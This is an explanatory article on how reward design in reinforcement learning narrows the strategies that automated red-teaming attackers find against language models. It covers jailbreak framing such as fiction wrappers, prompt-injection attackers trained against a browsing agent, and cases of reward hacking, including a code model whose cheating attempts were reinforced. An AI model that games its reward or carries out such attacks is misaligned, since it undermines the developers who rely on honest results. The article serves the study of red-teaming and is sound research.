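# Why intermediate rewards can narrow what automated attack agents find

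## What is an automated attack agent, and why does the range of its attacks matter?

An automated attack agent is a program that searches for inputs or actions that make another system fail. Its target may be a chatbot, a game-playing program or the software that drives a car, and developers run the agent to find failures before users or real adversaries do. When the target is a language model, this practice is called red teaming. People did most of it by hand at first, but human testers are slow and expensive. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for training one language model to write prompts that draw unwanted answers out of another.

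A target can usually fail in more than one way. An exploit is a specific way of making it fail that works repeatedly, and a strategy is a family of exploits that share a method, even if their wording differs. An attacker's range is how many distinct strategies it finds and how evenly it uses them. An attacker that repeats one exploit can have a high success rate but almost no range.

### Attacker, target and judge

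Most attack agents run in a loop with three parts. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, built a typical one from small open models. The attacker, a language model with 14 billion parameters, writes 16 attacks for each of 96 goals, which are harmful requests that the target should refuse. The target, a smaller model, answers all 1,536 attacks. A third model, the judge, reads each answer and marks the attack as a success or failure, and that mark is the attacker's entire reward. A training step then makes attacks like the successful ones more likely, and the loop starts again. Tava left descriptions of strategies out of the attacker's instructions, so any strategies that appear come from the attacker itself. In some runs, Tava also trained the target after every second attacker update to refuse attacks that had worked.

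The same loop can test a car. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, simulated a vehicle approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles an hour while a pedestrian crosses. At every time step, their attacker sets six numbers that control the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The judge here only checks for a collision. Koren and Kochenderfer also slightly penalize the attacker for each unlikely action, because an accident that requires absurd behaviour from the pedestrian is of little use to an engineer.

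### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Both attackers learn through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. The *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses, and the *action* is what it chooses. In the driving test, an action is one set of six numbers, and an attempt is a sequence of 50 or 100 actions. For a language model that attacks in a single message, the state is the goal and the action is the whole text of the attack. Training changes the agent's *policy*, the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state.

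The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Murphy's textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight reason to prefer the quicker route. At γ = 0, the agent would ignore everything except the next reward. Language-model training nearly always sets γ to 1. The reward there covers a complete response, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that there is no principled reason to count its earlier words for less. Lambert adds that discounting may matter again for models that take real steps in sequence, such as using tools or browsing the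 web. Attackers that work over many turns also take steps in sequence, and γ appears in the formula for potential-based shaping, one way of rewarding progress.

An agent that does not know which actions pay has to divide its attempts between *exploitation*, which means repeating what has paid before, and *exploration*, which means trying actions whose payoff is uncertain. (Exploitation in this sense is a technical term with no connection to attacks, though for an attacker that has just found its first exploit the two come to much the same thing.)

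*Entropy* measures how spread out a policy's choices are. If the policy picks option i with probability pᵢ, its entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. An attacker that always uses the same exploit has an entropy of 0, and one that uses ten equally often has an entropy of ln 10, about 2.30. The result depends on what counts as an option. A language model that keeps rewording the same trick has high entropy over wordings but zero entropy over strategies. Designers sometimes add an entropy bonus to the reward to keep a policy from settling too early, but the bonus normally applies to the text rather than the strategy.

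The last term is the *KL penalty*, short for Kullback–Leibler. Attackers built on language models start from a model that can already write, and unrestrained training can pull them far from it. Designers therefore subtract a charge for drift:

objective = average reward − β · D(π‖π₀), where D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. Hong and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the attacks close to natural language, since a policy trained only to maximize reward may drift into gibberish. As a side effect, it preserves some of the starting model's variety.

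How much variety the KL penalty protects depends on its weight, β, which is usually small. Suppose a starting model uses ten exploits equally often and the trained policy uses only one. The drift D is then ln 10, or 2.30. At β = 0.005, the weight Tava chose, the penalty would be about 0.012. If the reward for a success is 1, a gain of little more than one percentage point in success rate would offset the penalty for giving up the other nine exploits. (Tava applies the penalty to each word-piece within a more complicated formula, so this shows only the rough scale.) *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used an even lower weight, 0.001, and no entropy bonus, relying instead on a separate diversity term. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations drop the KL penalty entirely.

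### Group-relative policy optimization

Tava's loop uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), as does much current work on language models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for mathematical reasoning. The older standard method trains a second network, often as large as the first, to predict the reward, then reinforces whatever earns more than predicted. GRPO needs no second network because it has the agent make several attempts at the same goal and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.

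The amount by which an attempt beats that average, in units of the group's spread, is its *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose an attacker makes four attempts at a goal and only the first succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. Dividing each reward's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 for the success and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for each failure. The other cases are calculated the same way.

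| Successes among four attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to score |

The training step raises the probability of every word-piece in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every word-piece in an attempt with a negative one. A limit called clipping keeps any single update from changing these probabilities too much. In Tava's version, once a word-piece in a successful attack is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was when the update began, the reward term stops raising its probability.

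The formula doesn't account for how an attempt succeeded, so two successes by unrelated strategies get the same advantage as two near-copies of one attack. Several groups have measured attackers narrowing their range of attacks under this kind of reward, without any reward for partial progress.

### When success is rare

The first and last rows of the table show a practical problem. If all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls both cases "silent groups".

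When an attacker faces a well-defended target, most groups of attempts contain no success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of 16 contains no success with probability (1 − p)¹⁶. That is 19% of groups at p = 10%, 85% at 1%, and 98% at 0.1%. With only five attempts per goal, 59% of groups contain no success even at p = 10%. Tava's earlier study, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), observed this effect. Over the first three updates, the median success rate was 4.2%, and 39% of groups carried any learning signal. By the last three updates, the success rate had reached 40%, and 89% of groups carried a signal. If all goals had been equally hard, about 50% of groups would have carried a signal at the initial 4.2% success rate. The lower figure of 39% suggests that the attacker succeeded occasionally on some goals and almost never on others.

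One answer is to keep sampling until a group contains both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. That is about 10 attempts when p is 10% and about 100 when p is 1%. Another answer, used in *DAPO* (2025), is to discard groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail and draw new goals until the batch is full. This avoids wasted computation, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it discards most hard goals, so training concentrates on goals of medium difficulty. The objection is stronger for attack agents, because the method drops the goals an attacker has not yet achieved, where a new strategy would be most informative.

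When attacks rarely succeed, designers can also reward apparent progress. An *intermediate reward* is any extra reward that arrives before the end of an attempt, and the *shaped reward* is the success reward plus all such extras. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers that converse with the target over several turns. A judge model scores the target's reply at every turn from 0 to 1, and a second score rates the attacker's own messages for coherence and adherence to the assigned strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that these extra scores supply feedback early in training, when the attack reward is still sparse. For the easiest of their driving scenarios, Koren and Kochenderfer reduced the penalty for a failed attempt when the pedestrian ended up closer to the car. This partial credit comes at the end of an attempt, so it is not strictly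 an intermediate reward, but it serves the same purpose. Without it, the attacker had only the penalty for unlikely actions to guide it between collisions, and that penalty can lead it away from failures because a mature system fails only after a run of unlikely events.

Intermediate feedback is most needed when an attack takes many steps. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained to divert a web-browsing agent into long tasks such as sending emails or making bank transfers. OpenAI calls the success signals in this setting "sparse and delayed". Its attacker can try a draft on a simulated copy of the target and read a full trace of what the target did, which is richer feedback than a pass or a fail. Network intrusion also takes many steps. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration,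 Automation* (2026) reports that rewards for passing the known stages of an intrusion make training more stable but risk reward hacking, in which an agent collects the reward without doing what the designer meant.

GRPO gives progress rewards more influence than their size suggests, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four attempts all fail, but get progress scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.122, so the third attempt has an advantage of +1.63. That is almost as much as the +1.73 it would get for being the only real success among the four, even though it failed too. Some variants, including the one in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), leave out the division, which would give the third attempt an advantage of only +0.2.

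### Success rate and range

Suppose a target has ten weaknesses, each open to one exploit, and each exploit uses a different strategy. Attacker A makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds 900 times, always with the same exploit. Attacker B also makes 1,000 attempts, 100 with each exploit, and succeeds 600 times, 60 with each. The numbers are invented, but the contrast is realistic.

A is clearly the better attacker by success rate. Suppose the developer then closes the one hole that A exploits. A's success rate falls from 90% to zero, and if A is the only test, the target looks secure. B, run again unchanged, would still succeed in 54% of its attempts, because nine of its ten exploits still work. (This assumes that the fix does not affect the other nine. A good fix may well cover some neighbouring exploits, though there is less reason to expect this when the strategies are unrelated.) A's results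 are strong evidence that one hole is very easy to hit, and a developer with only a day to work on fixes should probably spend it on that hole, but they are no evidence about the rest of the target. Hong and colleagues similarly say of real attackers that low coverage means nobody has thoroughly evaluated the target.

The gap between A and B widens if the developer wants to train the target on the attacks, because A supplies 900 examples of one lesson and B supplies 60 examples of each of ten. Tava gives this as the reason to care about diversity, since a target that trains against similar attacks has fewer kinds of failure to learn from. OpenAI trains its browsing agent on the attacks its attacker finds. It also uses records of those attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model, where a thousand copies of one attack help little more than one copy does.

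Counting exploits is not quite enough either, because the count ignores how successes are divided among them. If B had found the same ten exploits but scored 510 of its 600 successes with one of them and 10 with each of the others, the entropy over exploits would fall from 2.30 to 0.75. That is about the entropy of an attacker that divides its successes equally between two exploits. All ten would still be in the log, but a training set drawn from it would contain mostly examples of one exploit.

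An agent whose attacks are varied but rarely work is no better. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observe that a language model produces attacks like this when it is prompted to write them but not trained on the results. They want an attacker that produces many attacks that are both different and effective. Effectiveness is easy to reward, because the success rate can be calculated directly from the judge's flags. Measuring range is harder, because somebody first has to decide when two attacks count as the same strategy, and Beutel and colleagues concede that defining diversity is a challenge.

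## Does an attack agent narrow when only final success is rewarded?

An attack agent can lose much of its variety even when only final success is rewarded. If one exploit succeeds slightly more often than another, an agent trained on success keeps shifting its attempts toward the better one, even while the worse one still works half the time. To tell how much intermediate rewards contribute to an attacker's repetitiveness, we therefore need to know how far it would have narrowed without them.

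### How a small difference in success rate compounds

Imagine an attacker that keeps a weight wᵢ for each exploit and picks exploits in proportion to their weights. At every update, it multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the exploit's success rate sᵢ:

wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp(η sᵢ)

The step size η sets how fast the attacker learns. Dividing the rule for one exploit by the rule for another gives the odds between them after t updates:

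w₁/w₂ = (starting odds) · exp(η t (s₁ − s₂))

Suppose two exploits start with equal weights, one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, and η = 1. Each update multiplies the odds of choosing the better exploit by e^0.1, or about 1.105. After 10 updates the odds are 2.7 to 1. After 50 they are e^5, or about 148 to 1, so the attacker uses the better exploit in 99.3% of its attempts. It has almost stopped using the other exploit, yet its overall success rate has risen only from 55% to 59.9%.

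The agent narrows slightly more slowly when there are more exploits. With one exploit that succeeds 60% of the time and nine that succeed 50% of the time, all equally common at the start, the best one grows from 10% of attempts to 94% over the same 50 updates. The entropy over exploits falls from 2.30 to 0.34.

The rule is called multiplicative weights. Natural policy gradient is a reinforcement-learning method that corrects each update for its effect on the policy's choices. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) points out that this method takes the same form as multiplicative weights for a standard kind of policy. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, but that changes every exploit's weight by the same factor, so the odds between exploits stay the same.

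Plain gradient training follows a slightly different equation. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive it for a learner that chooses among outcomes:

rate of change of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here p is the probability of an outcome and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Because p multiplies a, a common exploit gets a larger update than an equally good but rarer one. Sinha and colleagues describe the odds as growing exponentially, but that is too strong for the two exploits above, because the leader's advantage shrinks as the average reward rises toward the leader's reward. Solving their equation for this case gives odds of about 6 to 1 after 50 units of training time, compared with 148 to 1 for multiplicative weights, so both learners increasingly favor the leader but at very different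 speeds.

If two exploits succeed equally often, their relative odds never change under multiplicative weights. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reaches the same result for GRPO on average, but adds that random sampling can shift the odds and nothing then pulls them back. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) argues instead that GRPO amplifies any imbalance, because it samples and reinforces the more common answer more often. In its simulation with three equally correct answers, GRPO ended up on a single answer even when all three started out equally likely, and got there faster when they did not. On a grid with four equally rewarded peaks, Sinha and colleagues found that GRPO put most of its attempts on one peak despite an entropy bonus. The theories disagree on whether chance or a systematic push causes the narrowing, but in these small experiments it happened without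 any difference in reward.

### Does the KL penalty prevent narrowing?

The KL penalty might be expected to stop this, since it preserves some of the starting model's variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what a perfectly trained policy would look like under the usual form of this penalty:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

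The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each option y by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward R. If two exploits start out equally common, their final odds are exp((s₁ − s₂)/β). With β = 0.001, a common setting, and s₁ − s₂ = 0.1, the odds exceed 10⁴³ to 1. At Tava's weight of 0.005, they are still nearly 500 million to 1. These figures, too, indicate only a tendency. In this account, the narrowness comes from the objective itself, so better optimization or more computing power would not remove it.

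If the rewards are equal, the same formula leaves the starting odds unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that a weaker penalty does not help rare options in this case. An exploit that the starting model almost never tries stays rare relative to an equally successful common one.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the ideal policy will put any chosen share of its probability, short of 100%, on the best strategy once the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies, divided by β, passes a finite threshold. For two strategies that start out equally common, the threshold for a 99% share is ln 99, or about 4.6. At β = 0.005, a gap of only 2.3 percentage points in success rate is enough.

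Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. When every output either succeeds or fails, infinitely many policies achieve the maximum reward, including narrow and varied ones. As β approaches zero, the KL penalty selects one of them, the starting model with its failures removed. This policy keeps all the successful outputs in their original relative proportions.

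The two results differ in what they count as an option. Suppose again that two equally common strategies succeed 60% and 50% of the time. If the attacker can choose only between strategies, the gap of 0.1 never goes away, and a weak penalty leads to enormous odds in favour of the stronger one. If it can also learn which individual wordings fail, it can drop those, and both strategies then succeed every time. Dymetman's ideal policy would use them in the ratio 60 to 50. Such learning is possible in principle in Tava's experiments, because the target always gives the same answer to the same text. So the mathematics of the ideal policy does not make narrowing inevitable. It is still unclear whether a real attacker, after a few dozen updates, comes close to learning which wordings fail before it has abandoned the weaker strategy.

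Experience with language models suggests that an agent rewarded only for final success often does narrow. Dymetman starts from the observation that models trained on success alone become more accurate on a single attempt but solve fewer problems over many attempts, sometimes fewer than the model they started from. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists loss of entropy as a common problem with GRPO and similar methods. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) summarizes earlier theory that attributes this loss mainly to tokens that are already likely and also have high advantages, which fits the compounding described above.

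### An early report with a mixed reward

In June 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues reported narrowing in attackers trained with GRPO. Their method, AdvGRPO, doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding success, because the reward also included a score for the attacker's own messages, at half weight. That score partly rewarded following an assigned strategy, so some of the narrowing may have come from the instructions.

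Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment is still informative about entropy. They trained three attackers against GPT-4.1 for 200 steps, one with no entropy control and two with different kinds, and sampled eight attacks for each test goal. The attacker with no entropy control succeeded on 83.9% of its tests and almost always wrapped its request in the same kind of fiction. The second attacker received an entropy bonus on the first five tokens of each attack, where they thought the strategy was decided. Its token entropy ended at 1.60, compared with 1.02 for the first attacker, but it succeeded on only 73.4% of its tests. The third method rebalanced each update to hold entropy steady, and barely changed either success or variety.

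Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that the bonus had mostly changed superficial details of the framing. A slightly larger bonus made the attacks incoherent. They concluded that the attacker was narrowing in strategy, because it gets the reward for any framing that works and so has no reason to try another.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow attacks may also have left the target weaker against unfamiliar jailbreaks. A target trained alongside a 14-billion-parameter attacker gave harmful answers to 4.7% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, the same rate as a target trained with a rival method called AdvGame. On a collection of jailbreak prompts unlike the training attacks, it failed 24.0% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the AdvGame target. The two methods differ in other ways as well, which could also explain the gap.

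### Three runs with a success-only reward

In the first of two studies from November 2026, Tava removed the extra scores, leaving the judge's verdict as the only reward. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini-instruct, and the judge was a classifier from HarmBench. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates, with a target update after every second one.

After every attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 goals kept out of training, and scored them against the original target. That way, changes in the target's defences could not hide the attacker's progress.

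To measure variety, Tava used an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar content usually get embeddings that point in similar directions, and the *cosine distance* between two embeddings is small when they do. The measure built on this is *attack diversity retention* (ADR):

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

Here d_b(u) is the average cosine distance between all pairs of valid attacks written for goal b after update u, and d_b(0) is the same average for the untrained attacker. The sums run over the goals. An ADR of 1 means the attacks for a goal are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread.

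| Run | ADR at the final check | Goals achieved on the first attempt, before and after training | Share of successes from the commonest strategy family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 4% → 85% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0% → 58% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0% → 77% | 32% |

All three attackers lost more than a third of their spread while becoming far more successful. But ADR first rose to 1.41 in run 1 and 1.66 in run 2, and the three runs did not fall below 0.75 until updates 10 to 12. Tava chose to end training after seeing that all three runs were clearly below 0.75 at update 22, which makes the final margins look somewhat firmer than they are.

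The last column of the table is based on automatic labels that assign each successful attack to one of seven broad families. Across the three runs, attacks that framed the request as hypothetical or fictional grew from 14.4% of successes in the first three updates to 63.2% in the last three. Attacks that asked for the content in another format fell from 53.2% to 15.7%.

The share of successes in the largest family varied widely between runs. Run 1 ended with 79% of its successes in one family. Run 3 had 32%, 30%, 19% and 17% in its four largest, yet its ADR was the same. ADR measures how alike the attacks for one goal are, and it can fall while an attacker still uses several strategies fairly evenly. For a developer who wants a range of distinct strategies, run 1 is a much worse result than run 3.

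### Testing the causes

In the second study, Tava looked for the point in the training loop where the narrowing starts. The possible causes were changes in the target, oversized updates, the selection of attacks for training, measurement faults, a real advantage for some attacks, and the reward reinforcing that advantage. Tava ran three versions of the experiment, called arms. The co-trained arm repeated the first study, the frozen arm never updated the target, and the third arm halved the attacker's learning rate. The first 12 updates followed a plan fixed in advance, and Tava added the next 12 after seeing those results.

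| Arm | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 updates | Test attacks that succeeded after 12 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen target | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The attacker facing a frozen target lost variety sooner than the co-trained attacker, falling below 0.75 at update 10 rather than update 16, though the two ended close together. This suggests that the main cause of narrowing was not a changing target closing off exploits until only a few still worked. Target updates seem to delay narrowing, perhaps because they force the attacker to move on from exploits that stop working. The size of the delay is uncertain because each arm was run only once and chance differences were large. The two arms' ADR already differed by 0.16 at the first target update, even though their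 settings had been identical until then. Each target update was small, about 12 optimizer steps, so a target that learned faster might have had a different effect.

The attacker can narrow without very large updates. The half-rate arm made only small updates and still lost about 30% of its spread by the end. Large early updates may still make narrowing start sooner, since they could push the attacker into a narrow region it never leaves. The frozen arm had an enormous update near the start, and it narrowed first.

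After 12 updates, the half-rate attacker had kept nearly all its variety, but only 16% of its test attacks succeeded, so it had learned less. Tava therefore also compared the arms at similar levels of success. When between 40% and 50% of test attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.75 at half rate, compared with 0.93 for the co-trained arm and 0.68 for the frozen one. Each average is based on only one to four checkpoints, but in this comparison slower learning offered no clear protection against narrowing.

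The selection of training attacks is the easiest cause to rule out. Each update used at most 512 attacks, drawn at random from those with a nonzero advantage. The selected attacks were 0.98 to 1.01 times as varied as the full set and contained nearly the same mix of families.

### How much of the fall comes from the measurement?

Trained attackers write longer attacks, and longer texts tend to have embeddings that are closer together. Even among the untrained attackers in the first study, the average distance was between 0.239 and 0.261 for the shortest third of pairs and between 0.196 and 0.208 for the longest third. An attacker that only became wordier would therefore have a somewhat lower ADR, even if it still used all the same strategies.

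Tava's adjustment compares pairs of attacks within the same range of lengths, then combines the ranges with fixed weights. In the first study, it raised the three final ADR values from 0.63 to 0.71, from 0.61 to 0.68 and from 0.63 to 0.72. In the second, it raised ADR after 24 updates from 0.552 to 0.68 in the co-trained arm, from 0.519 to 0.57 in the frozen arm and from 0.705 to 0.84 in the half-rate arm. Length could therefore account for about half of the apparent narrowing in the half-rate arm and less in the other two.

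The correction for length is rough because, by the end, most pairs fell in the longest range, which has no upper limit, so their lengths still differed. When Tava had the co-trained attacker write a new set of test attacks, the correction added only about 0.02, compared with 0.13 before. Run 2 of the first study is better evidence that length doesn't explain all of the fall in ADR. Its attacks grew by only 16%, but its ADR fell as far as in the other two runs, where length roughly doubled.

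A measure based on exact wording showed no narrowing. For each pair of attacks, Tava calculated the share of three-word sequences that appeared in only one of the two. The average share was 0.95 at the first update and hardly changed afterwards in any arm.

Two attacks can use the same trick throughout and still score close to 1 on this measure, as long as they phrase it differently. For example, two 50-word attacks each contain 48 three-word sequences. If they share only their first four words, they have two sequences in common out of 94 distinct ones, and their score is 0.98. Embeddings are more sensitive to shared content, so the average embedding distance in the co-trained arm could fall by nearly half, from 0.211 to 0.109, while the wording remained different. The attacker most likely kept rewording similar attacks.

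Embeddings don't identify strategies either. In one of the first study's runs, the mix of families in the training attacks became more even between the first and last updates, while attacks within the same family moved closer together. That attacker narrowed by ADR but not by a count of families. The family labels come from the same encoder as ADR, so they aren't an independent check. Tava used only one encoder and had no people label the strategies.

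### Success breeds similar attacks

That leaves the advantage some attacks have over others, which Tava calls the success edge, and the way the reward reinforces that advantage. Together they would produce the same compounding as in the idealized learner.

To test whether resembling an earlier success helped an attack, Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous update. If the earlier attack had succeeded, the new one succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often than other new attacks during updates 2 to 12. This was true in all three arms, including the one with a frozen target. In the two arms where the target changed, the advantage was about as large just after a target update as between updates, so the target's extra training had not fixed the weaknesses the attacker was using.

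The clearest sign of one pattern taking over is how attacks begin. In the co-trained arm, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of training attacks during updates 7 to 11 and in 83% to 88% during the last four updates. Over the last six updates, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the rest 52%, almost the same gap as in the idealized example. The attacker had largely stopped using alternatives that still worked about half the time.

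These gaps don't prove that the favoured attacks were better to begin with. An attacker that practises one pattern may get better at it, which would create a gap where none existed. The gap could also come from errors by the judge, a single classifier that decided every success and whose decisions no person checked. If it too readily counts one kind of exchange as a success, the attacker would learn to produce that kind whether or not the target had really failed.

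Each update makes successful attacks more likely, so if the reward reinforces the edge, successful attacks should be more alike than attacks in general. Tava checked all 72 attacker updates in the first study, and the successful attacks were closer together every time. In the second study, the distance between successful attacks was 70% to 93% of the distance between all valid attacks. The gap was there from the first update, before training had changed anything.

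The advantages in the co-trained arm also shifted as the common opening spread. During updates 9 to 14, attacks with that opening had positive advantages on average. From update 17 onward, their average was close to zero, while the alternatives had clearly negative advantages for several updates. Group-relative scoring should produce this shift, because once nearly every attack in a group shares an opening, those attacks determine the group's average, and less successful alternatives fall below it.

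A simpler possible explanation is that a few lucky early attacks could have a large influence. When only one of 16 attacks succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, compared with +1.00 for each success when half of them succeed. Groups with a single success supplied between 45% and 66% of all positive advantage in the first three updates of the first study's runs, but less than 8% in the last three. Variety kept falling after their share had shrunk, which counts against this explanation, although their early influence may have lasted.

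There is still no direct evidence linking the reward to narrowing, because Tava did not measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely. In the first study's runs, a family's over-representation among successes barely predicted its growth at the next update, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. The correlations in the three later arms were higher, at 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30. Tava also did not change the reward in any arm, which would be the most direct test. It proposes adding a reward term for differences between attacks and checking whether ADR rises at the same level of success.

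Sinha and colleagues made a comparable change outside red teaming. They divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group, so that outcomes no longer gained an advantage from being common. On the grid with four equal peaks, the modified learner found all four, and its distance from the ideal distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional version, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

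## How can an intermediate reward narrow the search further?

Training on success alone turns a small difference between two exploits into a large one. An intermediate reward can create a difference between exploits that work equally well. It can also give an unfinished attempt more reward than a successful one, or lead the agent to a near miss that it can't get past. These problems show up differently in a training run, and not always in the success rate.

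### Progress that shows on only one route

Suppose an attacker has two routes into a target, A and B, and each succeeds in 20% of attempts. A success earns a reward of 1. The designer adds a progress reward of 0.3 for an event that happens in every attempt on route A, successful or not, and never on route B.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 20% |
| Average reward, success only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
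| Average shaped reward | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Under the success-only reward, the attacker has no reason to prefer either route. Under the shaped reward, A earns 2.5 times as much as B, so the attacker shifts towards A. Small advantages compound, which *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) calls a rich-get-richer loop. Under multiplicative weights with η = 1, the odds in favour of A reach e³, or about 20 to 1, after ten updates. The attacker appears to be learning because its average reward rises from 0.35 to 0.49 over those updates, but its success rate stays at 20%.

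With unequal visibility, attempts on route B may come just as close to success, but the designer's measure of progress doesn't capture this. For instance, a judge that gives partial credit for partly compliant answers rewards a gradual approach but gives nothing extra to an attack that either works at once or fails completely.

Rewards for agents that test network security can have the same bias. The agent in *Mind the Gap* (2024) earns 1,000 points for breaking into a machine and 100 for gathering information about it, and loses 10 for a wrong action. This makes sense if every exploit depends on the information, but the agent would earn less for an exploit that worked without it. A bonus for speed can also favour some exploits over others. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds taught an agent to try familiar exploits before it had evidence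 for them, and its final success rate on test machines fell by 8 percentage points.

A progress reward can also outweigh a difference in success rates. If B succeeded 40% of the time, its average reward would be 0.4, still less than A's 0.5. The attacker would move to A, the worse route, and its success rate would fall from 30% to 20%. It would favor B only if B succeeded more than half the time.

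Making the progress reward smaller limits this loss but doesn't protect tied exploits. With a reward of 0.03 instead of 0.3, the odds still reach 20 to 1, but after 100 updates instead of ten. GRPO may remove even that delay because it normalizes rewards within each group. If two attempts on each route all fail, the A attempts get an advantage of +1 and the B attempts −1, however small the progress reward is. At a success rate of 20%, about 41% of groups of four contain no success, and every such group that includes both routes now pushes the attacker toward A. *Kevin* (2025) describes a related problem in a model trained to write code for graphics processors. When the model couldn't produce correct code, the attempts that cheated were probably the only ones to earn a reward, and normalization reinforced them disproportionately.

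In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) tested agents on a grid with three routes to a goal, all blocked by locked doors. Picking up a key or opening a door earned 2 points. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors. When the goal was worth 10 points, all 100 agents ended up taking 24 steps and collecting 12 points on the way. When it was worth 1,000, they averaged 12.2 steps and 4.5 points on the way.

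The discount explains the difference. At γ = 0.9, a goal reward of 1,000 is worth 314 after 12 steps and 89 after 24, and a few 2-point rewards can't offset that loss. A goal reward of 10 is worth 3.1 after 12 steps and 0.9 after 24, so the rewards for extra keys and doors on the longer route can offset the loss.

Even the agents with the larger goal reward favoured a longer route at first, averaging 22.5 steps after 150 training episodes, but they had mostly switched to the short route by episode 1,550. Both sets of agents reached the goal every time from episode 350 onward, so comparing their success rates would not have shown that they were taking different routes.

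This experiment is better evidence that intermediate rewards steer an agent toward a particular route than that they reduce the range of routes it finds. Zhai and colleagues prove that a success-only reward would also have led to a single route, the shortest one. They also compared two sizes of goal reward but did not test the agent without the progress reward.

### Progress that pays better than finishing

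An agent can collect rewards for progress without finishing its task. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known case, in which an agent was trained to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent was rewarded for riding toward the goal but not penalized for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that headed toward the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

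The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) simplify the problem to a bicycle on a short track. The agent loses 1 point for every step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns an extra 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward therefore earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point and returns the bicycle to where it was. With no discount and no time limit, the agent can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

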